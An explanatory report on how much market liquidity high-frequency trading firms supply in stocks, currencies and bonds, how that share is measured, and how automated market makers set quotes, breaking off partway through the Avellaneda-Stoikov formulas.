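# How much market liquidity high-frequency trading supplies, and whether people can oversee it in real time

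## What market liquidity is and who supplies it

Market liquidity is the ease with which people can buy or sell an asset quickly and in large amounts without moving its price much. Shares in a large company are more liquid than a house. A shareholder can sell a few thousand dollars' worth in under a second at very close to the price on the screen, while a homeowner may wait months for a buyer or have to cut the price. To sell immediately, an owner needs someone ready to buy at that moment. In stocks, futures, currencies and government bonds, the buyer is now often a high-frequency trading firm, whose computer programs post, change and cancel orders within millionths of a second.

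Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Limit order books*, a survey of how modern markets match trades, that liquidity is hard to define formally, so they use three properties that the economist Albert Kyle set out in 1985. A liquid market is tight, meaning that entering and leaving a position costs little. It is deep, meaning that only a large order shifts the price. It is also resilient, meaning that the price recovers soon after a random shock. All three properties are visible in an order book.

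### A small order book

An order book lists all the buy and sell orders waiting on an exchange, with the best price first and, at equal prices, usually the earliest order first. Here is one for an invented company.

| | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell orders | $20.06 | 900 |
| | $20.04 | 500 |
| | $20.03 | 200 |
| Buy orders | $20.00 | 300 |
| | $19.99 | 500 |
| | $19.97 | 400 |
| | $19.90 | 1,000 |

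The bid, the highest price any buyer offers, is $20.00. The ask, the lowest price any seller will accept, is $20.03. The 3-cent gap between them is the spread. Depth is the quantity available at or near the best prices, here 300 shares at the bid and 1,200 within 3 cents of it.

A trader now enters an order to buy 200 shares at $20.01. No seller in the book will take that price, so the order waits. She has supplied liquidity, because the next person who wants to sell gets $20.01 instead of $20.00, and the spread has narrowed to 2 cents. Had she wanted the shares at once she would have offered $20.03, traded against the 200 shares waiting there, and left the best ask at $20.04. That would have been demanding liquidity. (The same pair goes by "provision" and "consumption" in *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015).)

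Traders call an order that waits a limit order and one that trades on arrival a market order. Gould and colleagues point out that the two do not differ in any other way. Each is an instruction with a size and a price, and the state of the book when it arrives determines which kind it is. A firm can therefore supply liquidity with one order and demand it with the next. A trader who waits may get a better price or may never trade at all, while one who trades immediately pays roughly the spread for the certainty of trading.

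Suppose a pension fund instead sells 1,500 shares into the original order book in the table, at whatever price it can get. The first 300 sell at $20.00, the next 500 at $19.99, then 400 at $19.97 and the last 300 at $19.90. The fund receives $29,953, an average of just under $19.97 a share. The best bid is now $19.90, half a percent lower, and the spread is 13 cents. The bid fell without any news about the company, because the sale was larger than the depth near the top of the book. Resiliency, in Kyle's sense, is how fast new buy orders fill the gap between $19.90 and $20.00.

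If the fund had refused to sell below $19.97, it would have sold 1,200 shares, and the other 300 would have stayed in the book as a sell order at $19.97. The fund would then have been supplying liquidity with those 300 shares, after demanding it to sell the first 1,200.

Traders can cancel waiting orders at any time before they are filled. If a single firm owned the buy orders at $19.99 and $19.97 and cancelled both just before the sale, the fund would sell 300 shares at $20.00 and 1,000 at $19.90, and would find no buyer in the book for the remaining 200.

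### The market maker's trade

A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the spread between the two prices. In the invented book, it might offer to buy 100 shares at $20.00 and to sell 100 at $20.03. If one trader sells it 100 shares and another buys 100 from it, it ends with no shares and a profit of $3.

Many American exchanges add a little to this by paying a rebate to the trader whose waiting order is executed and charging a fee to the trader on the other side. The *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, asked for public comment on how trading had changed, put the legal cap on that fee at 0.3 cents a share, with rebates typically somewhat lower. On the round trip above, the rebate would normally have been less than 60 cents.

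The market maker takes two risks to earn this income. The first is inventory risk, which is that the price may fall before it sells the shares it has bought. If the price drops 10 cents in that time, it loses $10, more than it earns from three good round trips. This risk would exist even if everyone in the market had the same information.

The other risk, adverse selection, is that the share's value changes and someone trades at the market maker's old price before the market maker can update it. Suppose the company announces a contract that adds 20 cents to the value of each share. If the market maker's offer to sell at $20.03 is still in the book, whoever reacts first can buy for $20.03 something now worth about $20.20, and the market maker loses about $17 on 100 shares. The buyer can do this with public information, by using a system that reads the announcement a thousandth of a second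 sooner. Gould and colleagues recount that Thomas Copeland and Dan Galai likened a limit order to a derivative contract in 1983, because whoever posts one gives everyone else the right to trade at a fixed price until the owner cancels it.

A market maker can protect itself by widening its spread, which raises trading costs for everyone, or by cancelling stale orders before anyone trades against them. The need to cancel in time is why speed is so valuable to firms that supply liquidity, and also why they cancel so many orders. The SEC reported that a firm layering the book with many bids and offers can cancel 90% of its orders or more, often within a second of posting them. On Nasdaq, the number of cancelled orders for every executed one rose from under 10 at the start of 2002 to over 30 by the end of 2009, according to *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010).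 A high cancellation rate does not prove bad faith, since a program must withdraw its old quote to change the price by even a cent. But the SEC did ask whether such orders were phantom liquidity that vanished when investors most needed it.

### From the trading floor to the server

Market makers existed long before computers. Before order books spread, a handful of dealers published the prices at which they would buy and sell, and everyone else could only accept or refuse them. Gould and colleagues compare this arrangement to ticket touts outside a concert. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the market maker was the specialist, a member responsible for the market in particular stocks. Specialists had advantages of time and place that nobody off the floor could match. In return, the exchange gave them affirmative obligations, which broadly required them to step in when buyers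 or sellers were missing, and negative obligations, which required them to hold back when the public could trade without help.

This system ended quickly. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of trading rules that stopped protecting slow manual quotes from faster markets that traded past them. In October 2006 the NYSE opened its quotes to fully automated access. According to the SEC, between January 2005 and October 2009 the exchange's share of volume in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%, and its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Over roughly the same years, the average trade in those stocks shrank from 724 shares to 268, while the number of daily trades rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million.

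Electronic firms took over the dealers' business. Angel, Harris and Spatt argue that they did it by being cheaper, and show that spreads fell and depth rose over the decade. Knight Capital, itself a trading firm, commissioned their paper and supplied many of the charts, so its favorable tone should be treated with some caution, even though the authors kept editorial control. The replacement itself is not in dispute, since the SEC, which had no commercial stake, also reported it. Although Angel and colleagues mostly admire the new market, they remark in passing that it runs with "little human interaction or real-time oversight", and they warn that no market-wide system existed to deal with a computer-generated meltdown as it happened.

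Most of the specialists' obligations disappeared when the specialists did. Some exchanges still contract with designated market makers, who accept duties to quote prices, but the SEC noted that the proprietary firms doing most of the market making had neither the specialists' privileges nor their duties.

### Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading

Journalists often use "algorithmic trading" and "high-frequency trading" interchangeably, but the difference affects what counts as human involvement. Algorithmic trading is the broader category. Under European law, it covers any trading in which a computer decides at least one feature of the order, such as its price, size or timing, or whether to send it. A program that only picks the venue or only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European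 Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, classifies trading as algorithmic even if a trader must approve each order before it is sent, because the machine chose the features that the trader is approving. Some firms had contested this point. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

High-frequency trading (HFT) is the fastest part of this. A pension fund that uses a program to slice a large sale into small pieces over an afternoon trades algorithmically, and nobody would call it a high-frequency trader. The SEC declined to give a single definition in 2010 and listed five traits that people usually attribute to such firms:

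- very fast programs for generating and routing orders;
- servers beside the exchange's own computers (co-location) and direct data feeds;
- very short holding periods;
- many orders cancelled soon after posting;
- a position close to zero at the end of the day.

European lawmakers went further and set specific criteria for high-frequency trading. The definition in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), listed under *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, requires infrastructure that cuts delay, a high rate of messages, and a system that decides on orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which the UK has kept in amended form, sets the minimum message rate at an average of 2 a second in one instrument, or 4 a second across all instruments on a venue.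 Over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, 2 a second comes to 61,200 messages, far more than a person could type but low by the standards of the fastest firms.

Only some HFT firms are mainly market makers, which post quotes and wait for others to trade. Others trade at once on price differences between related assets, such as a fund and the shares it holds, which usually means demanding liquidity. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) uses direct records from 2009 for 120 Nasdaq stocks. In those stocks, HFT firms demanded liquidity in a larger share of trading volume than they supplied it in. The share of market volume that involves HFT is therefore a poor measure of how much liquidity HFT supplies.

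### The firms

Proprietary trading firms trade with their own money and have no customers. Anyone on an exchange can trade against their orders, and these firms are the purest example of electronic market makers. The SEC saw a weakness in their lack of customers, because they have no long-standing relationships that might press them to keep quoting when market conditions are bad or a stock is thinly traded.

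Banks quote prices to clients through their broker-dealer arms. They may take on a block of shares too large for the order book to absorb without a sharp price move, then sell it gradually at their own risk. Some have also run proprietary desks that trade much as the independent firms do.

Wholesalers fill the orders of small investors. In the United States, an order placed through a brokerage app usually goes to one of these firms rather than to an exchange. The SEC examined the disclosures of eight brokers with many retail accounts and found that nearly 100% of their customers' market orders went to wholesalers, which commonly paid the broker 0.1 cents a share or less. Wholesalers pay for these orders because small investors are seldom the first to trade on news, so trading against them carries little adverse selection. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, complained in a 2021 speech that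 wholesalers need only refer to the best public quotes, whereas market makers on an exchange must compete order by order. Gensler (2021) also noted that one firm claimed to execute nearly half of all retail volume. None of this liquidity appears in a public order book. The categories of liquidity supplier overlap, since one company may trade for itself on exchanges and also run a wholesale business.

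### Two questions and a test

This arrangement raises two questions. The first is how much of the liquidity in today's markets high-frequency firms supply, and whether it is still there when prices fall and everyone wants to sell. The second is whether people at these firms can be said to oversee the trading in real time. They set a program's parameters, such as the largest position it may hold, and the program then trades within them without anyone approving each order.

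As a simple first test, a person oversees a system in real time if, while it runs, she has the information to see what it is doing, the understanding to judge whether something is wrong, and the time to change the outcome before the harm is done. In ESMA's example, a trader who approves each order has time, because the order waits for her. But if her screen shows only a price and a quantity, she may not know why the program chose them. EU rules require a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. With that general understanding, a supervisor would know that a program quotes on both sides of the market, but she might not know whether a sudden run of sales was a fault or a sensible response to bad news.

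By 2010, some exchanges were already responding to orders in less than a thousandth of a second, so nobody could have watched the 1,500-share sale in the invented order book and stopped it halfway. But if a faulty program repeated that sale every five seconds, a supervisor who needed a minute to recognise the fault and shut the program down would let about twelve sales through and prevent the rest. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much damage twelve sales can do, and someone could set a limit on that damage before the market opens.

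## How much liquidity high-frequency firms supply

The harm done by a faulty program, or by a group of programs that stop quoting together, depends partly on how much of the market they make up. Published estimates of HFT's share differ widely, even for the same exchange in the same year. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for ESMA, put HFT at 21% of the value traded on the Paris stock exchange in 2013 by one method and 45% by another. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) put it at roughly 80% for 37 large French stocks.

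All three figures count HFT firms' trades whether the firms supplied liquidity or took it. To find the share of liquidity that HFT firms supplied, a researcher needs records that show which order in each trade was waiting in the order book and whether an HFT firm placed it.

### Four kinds of trade

Ibikunle and colleagues have such records for Nasdaq, and they sort each trade into one of four groups: an HFT firm traded with another HFT firm, an HFT firm demanded liquidity from another kind of trader, another kind of trader demanded liquidity from an HFT firm, or no HFT firm took part. Here is an invented day on which 100 shares change hands.

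| | HFT firm supplied | Someone else supplied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFT firm demanded | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Someone else demanded | 10 | 57 | 67 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 100 shares traded, HFT firms were on both sides of 15, only supplied liquidity for 10, and only demanded it for 18. They therefore supplied liquidity for 25% of the volume and demanded it for 33%, and at least one HFT firm took part in 43%. Every share traded has a buyer and a seller, so 100 shares make 200 sides, of which HFT firms took 25 + 33 = 58, or 29%.

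A newspaper could report any of these four numbers as "the HFT share". A reader who took the 43% for the share of liquidity that HFT firms supply would overstate that share by 18 percentage points. A pension fund manager might prefer a fifth number, the share of liquidity that investors other than HFT firms get from HFT firms. Those investors demanded 67 shares and got 10 of them from HFT firms, which is 15%. The 25% also includes the 15 shares that HFT firms traded among themselves, which gave outside investors no liquidity.

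The measure also leaves out waiting orders that nobody trades against. In the invented order book for the pension fund's sale, the bid for 1,000 shares at $19.90 would not have counted on a quiet day, because nobody would have sold at so low a price. It counted on the day of the sale because the fund sold its last shares at that price. The supplied share therefore measures the liquidity that traders used, and an HFT firm's share of the depth on offer could be higher or lower.

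### What the Nasdaq records show

The records cover 120 stocks, some with their main listing on Nasdaq and others on the NYSE. For each trade, they give the time to the millisecond, the price, the size, which side demanded liquidity, and whether each side was an HFT firm. Academics have relied on this sample more than on any other because public trade data do not identify the traders.

On the average stock-day in 2009 (one stock on one day), HFT firms supplied the liquidity for 25.0% of the volume and demanded it for 33.1%. Given those averages, the share of volume that involved any HFT firm could be anywhere from 33.1%, if HFT firms supplied only each other, to 58.1%, if they never traded with each other. The invented table has nearly the same totals, but the numbers inside it are only one possible breakdown.

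Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) and Carrion (2013) studied the same Nasdaq sample and found that HFT firms supplied a higher percentage of liquidity, mainly because they weight by volume. An average over stock-days gives a small company as much weight as a large one. Suppose that HFT firms supply 40% of the liquidity in a stock that trades 9 million shares a day and 10% in a stock that trades 1 million. The simple average is 25%, but the volume-weighted average is 37%, because the firms supplied 3.7 million of the 10 million shares traded.

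HFT firms supplied less than 11% of the volume on a quarter of the stock-days and more than 37.5% on another quarter, with the higher shares mostly in the busiest stocks. Bellia and colleagues cite Brogaard (2010), in which HFT firms took part in 68.5% of the dollar volume of US stocks. That is above the 58.1% maximum that the simple averages allow, so weighting clearly makes a large difference. The average across stock-days is more useful to a small company that wants to know who trades its shares, while the dollar-weighted average is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how much of the market's money depends on HFT firms.

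### Estimating the share after 2009

The Nasdaq records end in 2009. To estimate the two HFT shares for later years, Ibikunle and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict them from 24 public variables on prices, volume, trading costs, depth and volatility. The training data paired these variables with the HFT shares in Nasdaq's records for each stock and day.

The model is a large collection of decision trees. One tree might first split stock-days by number of trades, then split each group by the depth at the best prices, and so on until each group contains only a few similar stock-days. The tree's prediction for a new stock-day is the average HFT share of the 2009 stock-days in the same group. The model averages the predictions of all the trees, each grown with some randomness so that their errors partly cancel.

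Volume and depth matter most in the fitted model. Predicted supply and demand both rise with the number of trades, but supply rises with the depth of the book while demand falls. Predicted demand also rises with intermarket sweep orders, which traders use to hit the quotes on several exchanges at once. The researchers applied the model to 8,314 US stocks from January 2010 to October 2023, about 9.4 million stock-days. On average, HFT firms supplied an estimated 20.8% of liquidity and demanded an estimated 31.6%. The estimated share supplied stayed near 19% through 2019 and rose in 2020 and 2021. These averages count all stocks equally, so HFT firms' share of dollars traded is probably higher.

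Measuring the liquidity HFT firms supply separately from the liquidity they demand is useful because more supply has been associated with narrower spreads and more demand with wider ones. A single HFT figure would combine the two.

Ibikunle and colleagues ran several checks on how reliable the model's estimates for 2023 are, since its labelled trades end in 2009.

- They trained the model on the first half of 2009 and compared its predictions with the actual shares in the second half. It beat five standard public proxies, such as the ratio of quotes to trades.
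- They looked at two changes in the value of speed. After the exchange NYSE Amex added a delay of 700 microseconds (millionths of a second) to each round trip in 2017, the estimated shares in its stocks fell by 2.8% for demand and 4.6% for supply, relative to their earlier averages. After Nasdaq sped up one of its data feeds in 2011, both rose slightly.
- They turned to Euronext Paris, where the French regulator labelled HFT participants until 2017. A model trained on 2009 data from Paris predicted the actual Paris shares in 2017 about as well as it did in 2010.

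The Paris check is the most persuasive because the researchers could compare predictions with real labels eight years later. However, it tested the method with a new model trained on Paris data, not the Nasdaq model itself. No labelled data exist for testing the Nasdaq model on American trading in 2017 or 2023.

The model's estimates also rank stocks well, but they are weak evidence about whether HFT supply in one stock rose or fell from one day to the next. Its predictions explain 82% of the variation in HFT shares across the Nasdaq sample, which mostly reflects its ability to tell a heavily traded stock from a quiet one. Once the researchers remove lasting differences between stocks, along with shocks common to a whole day, the predictions explain 3% of the remaining variation for supply and 0.8% for demand. In Paris, the corresponding figures are all below 0.4%.

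The estimated level has another problem. Each tree predicts an average of 2009 values, so the model can never predict a share higher than the highest in its 2009 data. And if HFT firms had gradually replaced other market makers while volume, depth and the other inputs stayed the same, the estimates would not change. The flat estimate near 19% from 2010 to 2019 could therefore mean that HFT supply was stable or that the model could not detect a change. Tests that check only the direction of a change, such as the Amex delay, cannot settle which is true.

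### US stocks in 2025

In the newest estimate for the US market as a whole, O'Connor (2025) writes in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* that non-bank market makers and HFT firms account for close to 45% of all share volume. He heads market-structure analysis at Liquidnet, a broker that executes large orders for institutions. He gives no method and does not separate the volume in which these firms supply liquidity from the volume in which they take it.

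The 20.8% and 45% figures are measured differently, so the gap between them is not evidence of growth. O'Connor counts all trading by a broad group of firms and seems to weight by shares, while Ibikunle and colleagues count one side of the trade and weight all stocks equally.

Much of today's volume also never reaches an exchange. The exchange operator Cboe reports in its *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) that off-exchange trading made up 50.6% of all US share volume, the first year above half. Dealers trading for their own account handled 81.3% of that off-exchange volume, or about 41% of the whole market. These dealers include banks as well as wholesalers, so the 41% is not HFT's share either. Still, a measure built on one exchange's order book in 2009 misses off-exchange trading, where a large part of investors now trade.

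The wholesalers that fill small investors' orders are the exception in that they publish figures for each firm. An SEC regulation, Rule 605, makes them disclose how many shares they execute and at what quality. Global Trading's *SIG & HRT lead 2025 retail volume and execution-quality gains* (2025), a trade-press analysis, gives these totals for July 2025:

| Firm | Shares executed (billions) |
|---|---|
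| Citadel Securities | 27.7 |
| Virtu | 17.6 |
| Susquehanna (SIG) | 10.4 |
| Hudson River Trading (HRT) | 10.4 |
| Jane Street | 8.2 |

The five firms' individual figures add up to 74.3 billion shares, but the same article gives 58 billion for the five largest firms, and elsewhere gives 9.9 billion for Hudson River. Citadel Securities filled 37% of the five firms' shares if the total is 74.3 billion, or 48% if it is 58 billion. The ranking of the firms is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

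These numbers come closer to measuring liquidity supplied than most volume figures do, because a wholesaler that fills a customer's market order from its own account is supplying liquidity. Whether this counts as high-frequency trading depends on the definition. Bellia and colleagues name Citadel and Virtu as typical pure HFT companies, so all of these shares would count under a definition by type of firm. But filling a customer's order privately does not require posting and cancelling thousands of public quotes, and a regulator could not classify these trades by order lifetime because there would be no public order to time.

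### The European range of 24% to 43%

People still quote a range of 24% to 43% for HFT's share of trading in European stocks. The law firm CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a web summary last updated in March 2026, gives this range and no newer figure. Both numbers come from the study by Bouveret and colleagues, which used trades from May 2013.

They collected data on 100 stocks from nine countries, Britain among them, traded on 12 venues. The data held about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, meaning new, changed and cancelled orders. The two percentages are the results of two definitions applied to the same month:

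- By type of firm, the researchers classed 20 of 394 trading groups as HFT, from the groups' websites, press articles, industry events and sometimes talks with supervisors. These groups had 24% of the value traded.
- By order lifetime, a group counted as HFT in a given stock if the fastest tenth of its changes and cancellations there came within 100 milliseconds. This gave 43%.

Investment banks account for most of the gap between the 24% and 43% estimates. They handled 61% of value traded, and about a third of their trading met the lifetime test. The study gives 24% as a lower bound, since it excludes the banks' own HFT desks, and 43% as a likely upper bound, since a bank with one fast desk may have its slower client business counted too.

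The upper figure depends heavily on the choice of 100 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds the share falls to 37%, and at 500 it rises to 60%. Shares by venue also vary a good deal:

| Venue | HFT share of value traded, by type of firm | By order lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| BATS Europe | 40% | 60% |
| Turquoise | 34% | 63% |
| Borsa Italiana | 25% | 20% |
| Euronext Paris | 21% | 45% |
| Deutsche Börse | 21% | 35% |
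| London Stock Exchange | 21% | 32% |
| Irish Stock Exchange | 8% | 19% |
| Spanish Stock Exchange | 0% | 32% |

The Spanish figure is zero because no HFT firm was a direct member of that exchange, and the count excluded any that traded there through a broker. On the Italian exchange the "lower bound" is higher than the "upper bound", evidently because some firms that specialise in HFT did not cancel orders fast enough to pass the lifetime test. This is a reason to treat the two numbers as different measures rather than as limits on the true value.

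Neither number measures liquidity supplied. The study attributes 24% to HFT firms, 61% to investment banks and 15% to everyone else. These shares add up to 100%, so the researchers must have divided up both sides of every trade, and their 24% corresponds to the 29% in the invented day above. HFT firms' share of liquidity supplied could have been higher or lower. Bouveret and colleagues listed HFT's actual contribution to liquidity among the questions for further research.

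In the study, HFT firms' share was largest for orders. They sent 58% of orders when the study identified them by type of firm, and 76% when it identified them by order lifetime. These shares show how much traffic exchanges must handle, but they are a weak measure of liquidity, because an order withdrawn after a tenth of a second counts as much as one that stays open all afternoon.

### Who counts as a high-frequency trader

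Regulators have used three kinds of test, and the choice explains much of the disagreement between published shares.

The 24% figure comes from classifying firms by type. This method is simple, but it leaves out high-frequency trading by banks and counts all of a specialist firm's activity, including its slower trades.

Order-lifetime tests classify traders by their behaviour. The French regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers, applies one each year to every participant in its market. A participant passes if its cancelled orders last less time than the average order in the book and it cancels at least 100,000 a year. It also passes if it cancels at least 500,000 orders within a tenth of a second of placing them and the fastest 1% of its cancellations take less than 500 microseconds. Banks that pass go into a "mixed" category.

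This helps to explain why the three figures for Paris differ. The ESMA researchers' 21% excludes banks, and their 45% includes banks in the stocks where the banks were fast. Bellia and colleagues count both the pure and the mixed categories, and they study only the CAC 40, the main index of large French companies, where HFT is heaviest. Their 80% therefore reflects both a broader definition of HFT and busier stocks, but the published totals do not show how much each contributes.

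The third approach is to count messages. The EU's current threshold is 2 messages a second, and Germany's 2013 HFT law set its threshold at more than 2 messages a second or 75,000 a day. *Algorithmic and High Frequency Trading*, from the industry body FIA, describes how ESMA considered both an absolute count and a comparison with other traders in a 2014 consultation. European lawmakers chose the absolute count. Canada's regulator instead picked out traders with more than about 11 orders per trade.

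A ratio like Canada's would have missed many of the firms in the ESMA sample. Among traders that belonged to HFT firms, the median ratio was about 18, but a quarter had ratios of about 3 or less. Some HFT strategies do not need many orders. A firm that waits for a price gap between two exchanges and then trades at once sends few messages, yet it may be among the fastest in the market.

Bouveret and colleagues argue that a high ratio of orders to trades mostly identifies market makers. Ibikunle and colleagues find that in US stocks from 2012 to 2022, a high ratio of cancellations to trades went with more HFT demand for liquidity and less HFT supply. Both may be right, because the first claim is about firms and the second is about stocks. A market-making firm may cancel more than other firms do, while the stocks with the most cancellations may be those where fast traders keep trading against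 stale quotes and every market maker often has to cancel its own. The American result also depends on the paper's own estimated HFT shares, which have the weaknesses described above, but it is a warning against using a stock's cancellation rate as a stand-in for how much liquidity HFT firms supply in it.

### Currencies

Figures from June 2026 are available for currencies, but they cover a small part of the market. Jones and Houston (2026) presented them to a European Central Bank (ECB) contact group of currency-market professionals. Each works for a company that owns one of the two main public order books for spot trading, meaning trades for near-immediate delivery. Jones works for the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which runs LSEG Matching, and Houston works for CME Group, which runs EBS Market.

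They divide traders into banks and non-banks. The ECB's *Agenda* (2026) for the meeting describes HFT firms as one part of the non-bank group. For each group they give the median time that an order stays in the book and a "make:take" ratio, which compares how much of the group's own trading supplies liquidity with how much demands it.

| | Banks | Non-banks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied : demanded, EBS Market | 60:40 | 37:63 |
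| Supplied : demanded, LSEG Matching | 55:45 | 33:67 |
| Median order life, EBS Market | 290 seconds | 2.95 seconds |
| Median order life, LSEG Matching | 181 seconds | 1.64 seconds |

The 37:63 ratio means that when non-banks trade on EBS, they are the waiting side 37% of the time. Calculating their share of all the liquidity supplied there also requires their share of all trading, which the ratios do not give directly.

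A rough figure is possible, though. Every trade has exactly one supplier and one demander, so across the whole venue half of all the sides must be suppliers. If banks and non-banks were the only traders on EBS, and *n* were the non-banks' share of all sides, then

0.60 × (1 − *n*) + 0.37 × *n* = 0.50

and *n* would be about 0.43. Non-banks would then supply 0.37 × 0.43 ÷ 0.50, or about 32% of the liquidity. The same sum for LSEG Matching gives about 15%. This assumes that the ratios are averages weighted by volume, and that nobody else trades there. If hedge funds that mostly demand liquidity formed a separate third group, the non-banks' part would be smaller.

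*Bank vs non-bank* (2026), an article on the trade site Risk.net, gives higher numbers from the same presentation. It puts non-banks at about 33% of liquidity providers on LSEG Matching, up from 20% in January 2022, and at about 40% on EBS. The article does not specify whether these percentages are shares of firms or of volume. If they are shares of firms, 33% of providers could well supply only 15% of the liquidity.

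Counting orders would be a misleading way to measure liquidity because some traders replace their orders much more often than others. On EBS, a typical bank order stays in the book for 290 seconds and a typical non-bank order for about 3. If a bank and a non-bank each kept one bid of the same size in the book all day and replaced it at those intervals, the non-bank would send about 98 orders for every one from the bank. It would account for 99% of the orders but supply only half the liquidity.

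The business is also becoming concentrated in fewer firms. EBS had roughly 90 non-bank market makers in 2016 and has since lost more than half of them, mostly the smallest. According to the ECB's *Summary of the Discussion* (2026), meeting participants agreed that non-banks matter most in fast pricing of the main currencies and usually offer liquidity in small sizes.

Both venues handle only a small share of currency trading. Lambert (2026), in *The Last Look…*, a column for currency traders, notes that neither publishes its order-book volume. He assumes they handle $25–35 billion a day together, about 1% of the nearly $3 trillion in daily spot trading. Using data from the Bank for International Settlements, which surveys currency trading worldwide, he estimates that non-banks, including hedge funds, account for about 12% of all spot trading. Banks match much of the rest internally or trade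 it directly with clients. Still, Lambert regards the two order books as the market's barometer because traders everywhere take prices from them. A firm that supplies a third of the liquidity on one of them may therefore influence far more trades than it takes part in.

### Government bonds and futures

The figure for US government bonds is old. Global Trading's *Market Structure*, an article on the Treasury market, cites Michael Spencer, who put HFT firms at around 55% of the volume on BrokerTec in 2012. Spencer was then chairman of ICAP, the broker that owned BrokerTec, an electronic platform that began as a market among dealers. His figure covers only trading volume on that platform.

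HFT firms' share of trading on BrokerTec does not carry over to the Treasury market as a whole. Dealers also trade heavily with their clients, and by 2023 the volume of those trades exceeded that of trading among dealers, according to the research firm Coalition Greenwich. Dealers and trading firms also stream prices privately to one another, and BrokerTec's published volumes exclude such trades. In 2017 the US Treasury recommended that trade reports in TRACE, the system that collects bond trades for regulators, identify HFT firms. That would let officials calculate the firms' share of the whole market instead of relying on what a platform's chairman chose to disclose.

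The calculation that worked for EBS fails for currency futures. Jones and Houston give ratios in which non-banks supply and demand liquidity equally (50:50) and banks mostly demand it (25:75). Half of all trade sides must supply liquidity, but these two groups together would supply less than half unless banks did not trade at all. Either some other group supplies more than it demands, or the ratios are not weighted by volume. In both cases, no one can derive from the ratios how much of the liquidity in currency futures comes from HFT firms.

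There seems to be no current public figure that separates the liquidity high-frequency firms supply from the rest in futures on share indexes, government bonds and commodities. This is a serious gap because these markets are among the most heavily automated in the world.

### The newest figures side by side

| Market | Newest figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | 20.8% (Ibikunle and colleagues) | 2010–2023 average | Liquidity supplied, estimated, all stocks weighted equally |
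| US stocks | About 45% (O’Connor) | 2025 | Volume, with all non-bank market makers |
| US retail orders off exchange | 58 or 74 billion shares, five firms (Global Trading) | July 2025 | Shares filled, mostly liquidity supplied |
| European stocks | 24% or 43% (Bouveret and colleagues) | May 2013 | Value traded, both sides |
| European stocks | 58% or 76% (Bouveret and colleagues) | May 2013 | Orders sent |
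| Currencies, EBS and LSEG | 37% and 33% of non-banks' own trading (Jones and Houston) | June 2026 | Supply as a part of one group's trading |
| US Treasuries, BrokerTec | About 55% (Global Trading) | 2012 | Volume on one platform |
| Currency futures | 50% of non-banks' own trading (Jones and Houston) | June 2026 | Supply as a part of one group's trading |
| Other futures | None | | |

Only the 20.8% figure is a direct estimate of the share of a whole market's liquidity that HFT firms supply, and it depends on a model trained on trades from 2009. Such estimates are rare mostly because outside researchers have access only to the few samples that exchanges and regulators have released. Exchanges know which member sent each order, and regulators can request those records, as ESMA did in 2013. The Paris trade data continue, but the label that marks HFT participants stops in 2017.

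## How an automated market maker sets its quotes, and how fast

The orders in those totals come from programs that repeat a short cycle. Each program reads the latest market data, estimates what the asset is worth, adjusts that estimate for the shares it already holds, and adds a margin on each side to get a bid and an ask. It then checks both orders against the firm's limits, sends them to the exchange, and cancels them when they go out of date. Firms keep their programs secret, so the best public guide to the pricing steps is a group of academic models, many of them based on one published in 2008.

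### One turn of the cycle

The exchange's data feed lists each new order, cancellation and trade. The program uses this feed to update its own copy of the order book, then makes a first estimate of fair value from that copy. The simplest estimate is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask. With a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.03, the mid-price is $20.015.

The mid-price can be out of date. If the price of a stock-index future has just jumped in Chicago, the shares in that index are probably worth more than their quoted prices elsewhere. Capponi, Figueroa-López and Yu (2021) therefore build a market-making model that puts forecasts of the asset's value directly into the quotes.

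Once the program has its bid and ask, software checks them against limits, such as those on price and size, and the orders go to the exchange. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes how the exchange processes them. An order first reaches a gateway, a computer that verifies the message and runs more risk checks. A sequencer merges the messages from all the gateways into a single queue for each stock. The matching engine works through the queue one message at a time, and either executes each order or adds it to the book. The exchange then reports privately to the traders involved and publishes the change to everyone, which starts the next cycle for this firm and its competitors.

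Programs differ in how soon they cancel unfilled orders. In *Buy Low Sell High*, a model of an ultra-fast market maker, the program cancels each limit order if nobody fills it within an instant, and it brings its stock of shares to zero by the end of the trading day. One reason to wait longer is that a program loses its place in the queue at that price when it cancels an order and reposts it. Another is that if it changes its quotes too often, nobody may have time to trade against them.

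### The formulas for the quotes

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, break the pricing into two steps. The program first works out a reservation price, which is what a share is worth to this particular firm given the shares it already holds. It then places a bid and an ask at equal distances from that price. The formulas are

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

total spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

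where r is the reservation price, ln is the natural logarithm, and the other symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Mid-price | $100 |
| q | Shares held (negative if the firm has sold shares it must buy back) | 2 |
| γ (gamma) | Risk aversion: how much the firm dislikes uncertain profits | 0.1 |
| σ (sigma) | Volatility: the typical size of a price move over one session | $2 |
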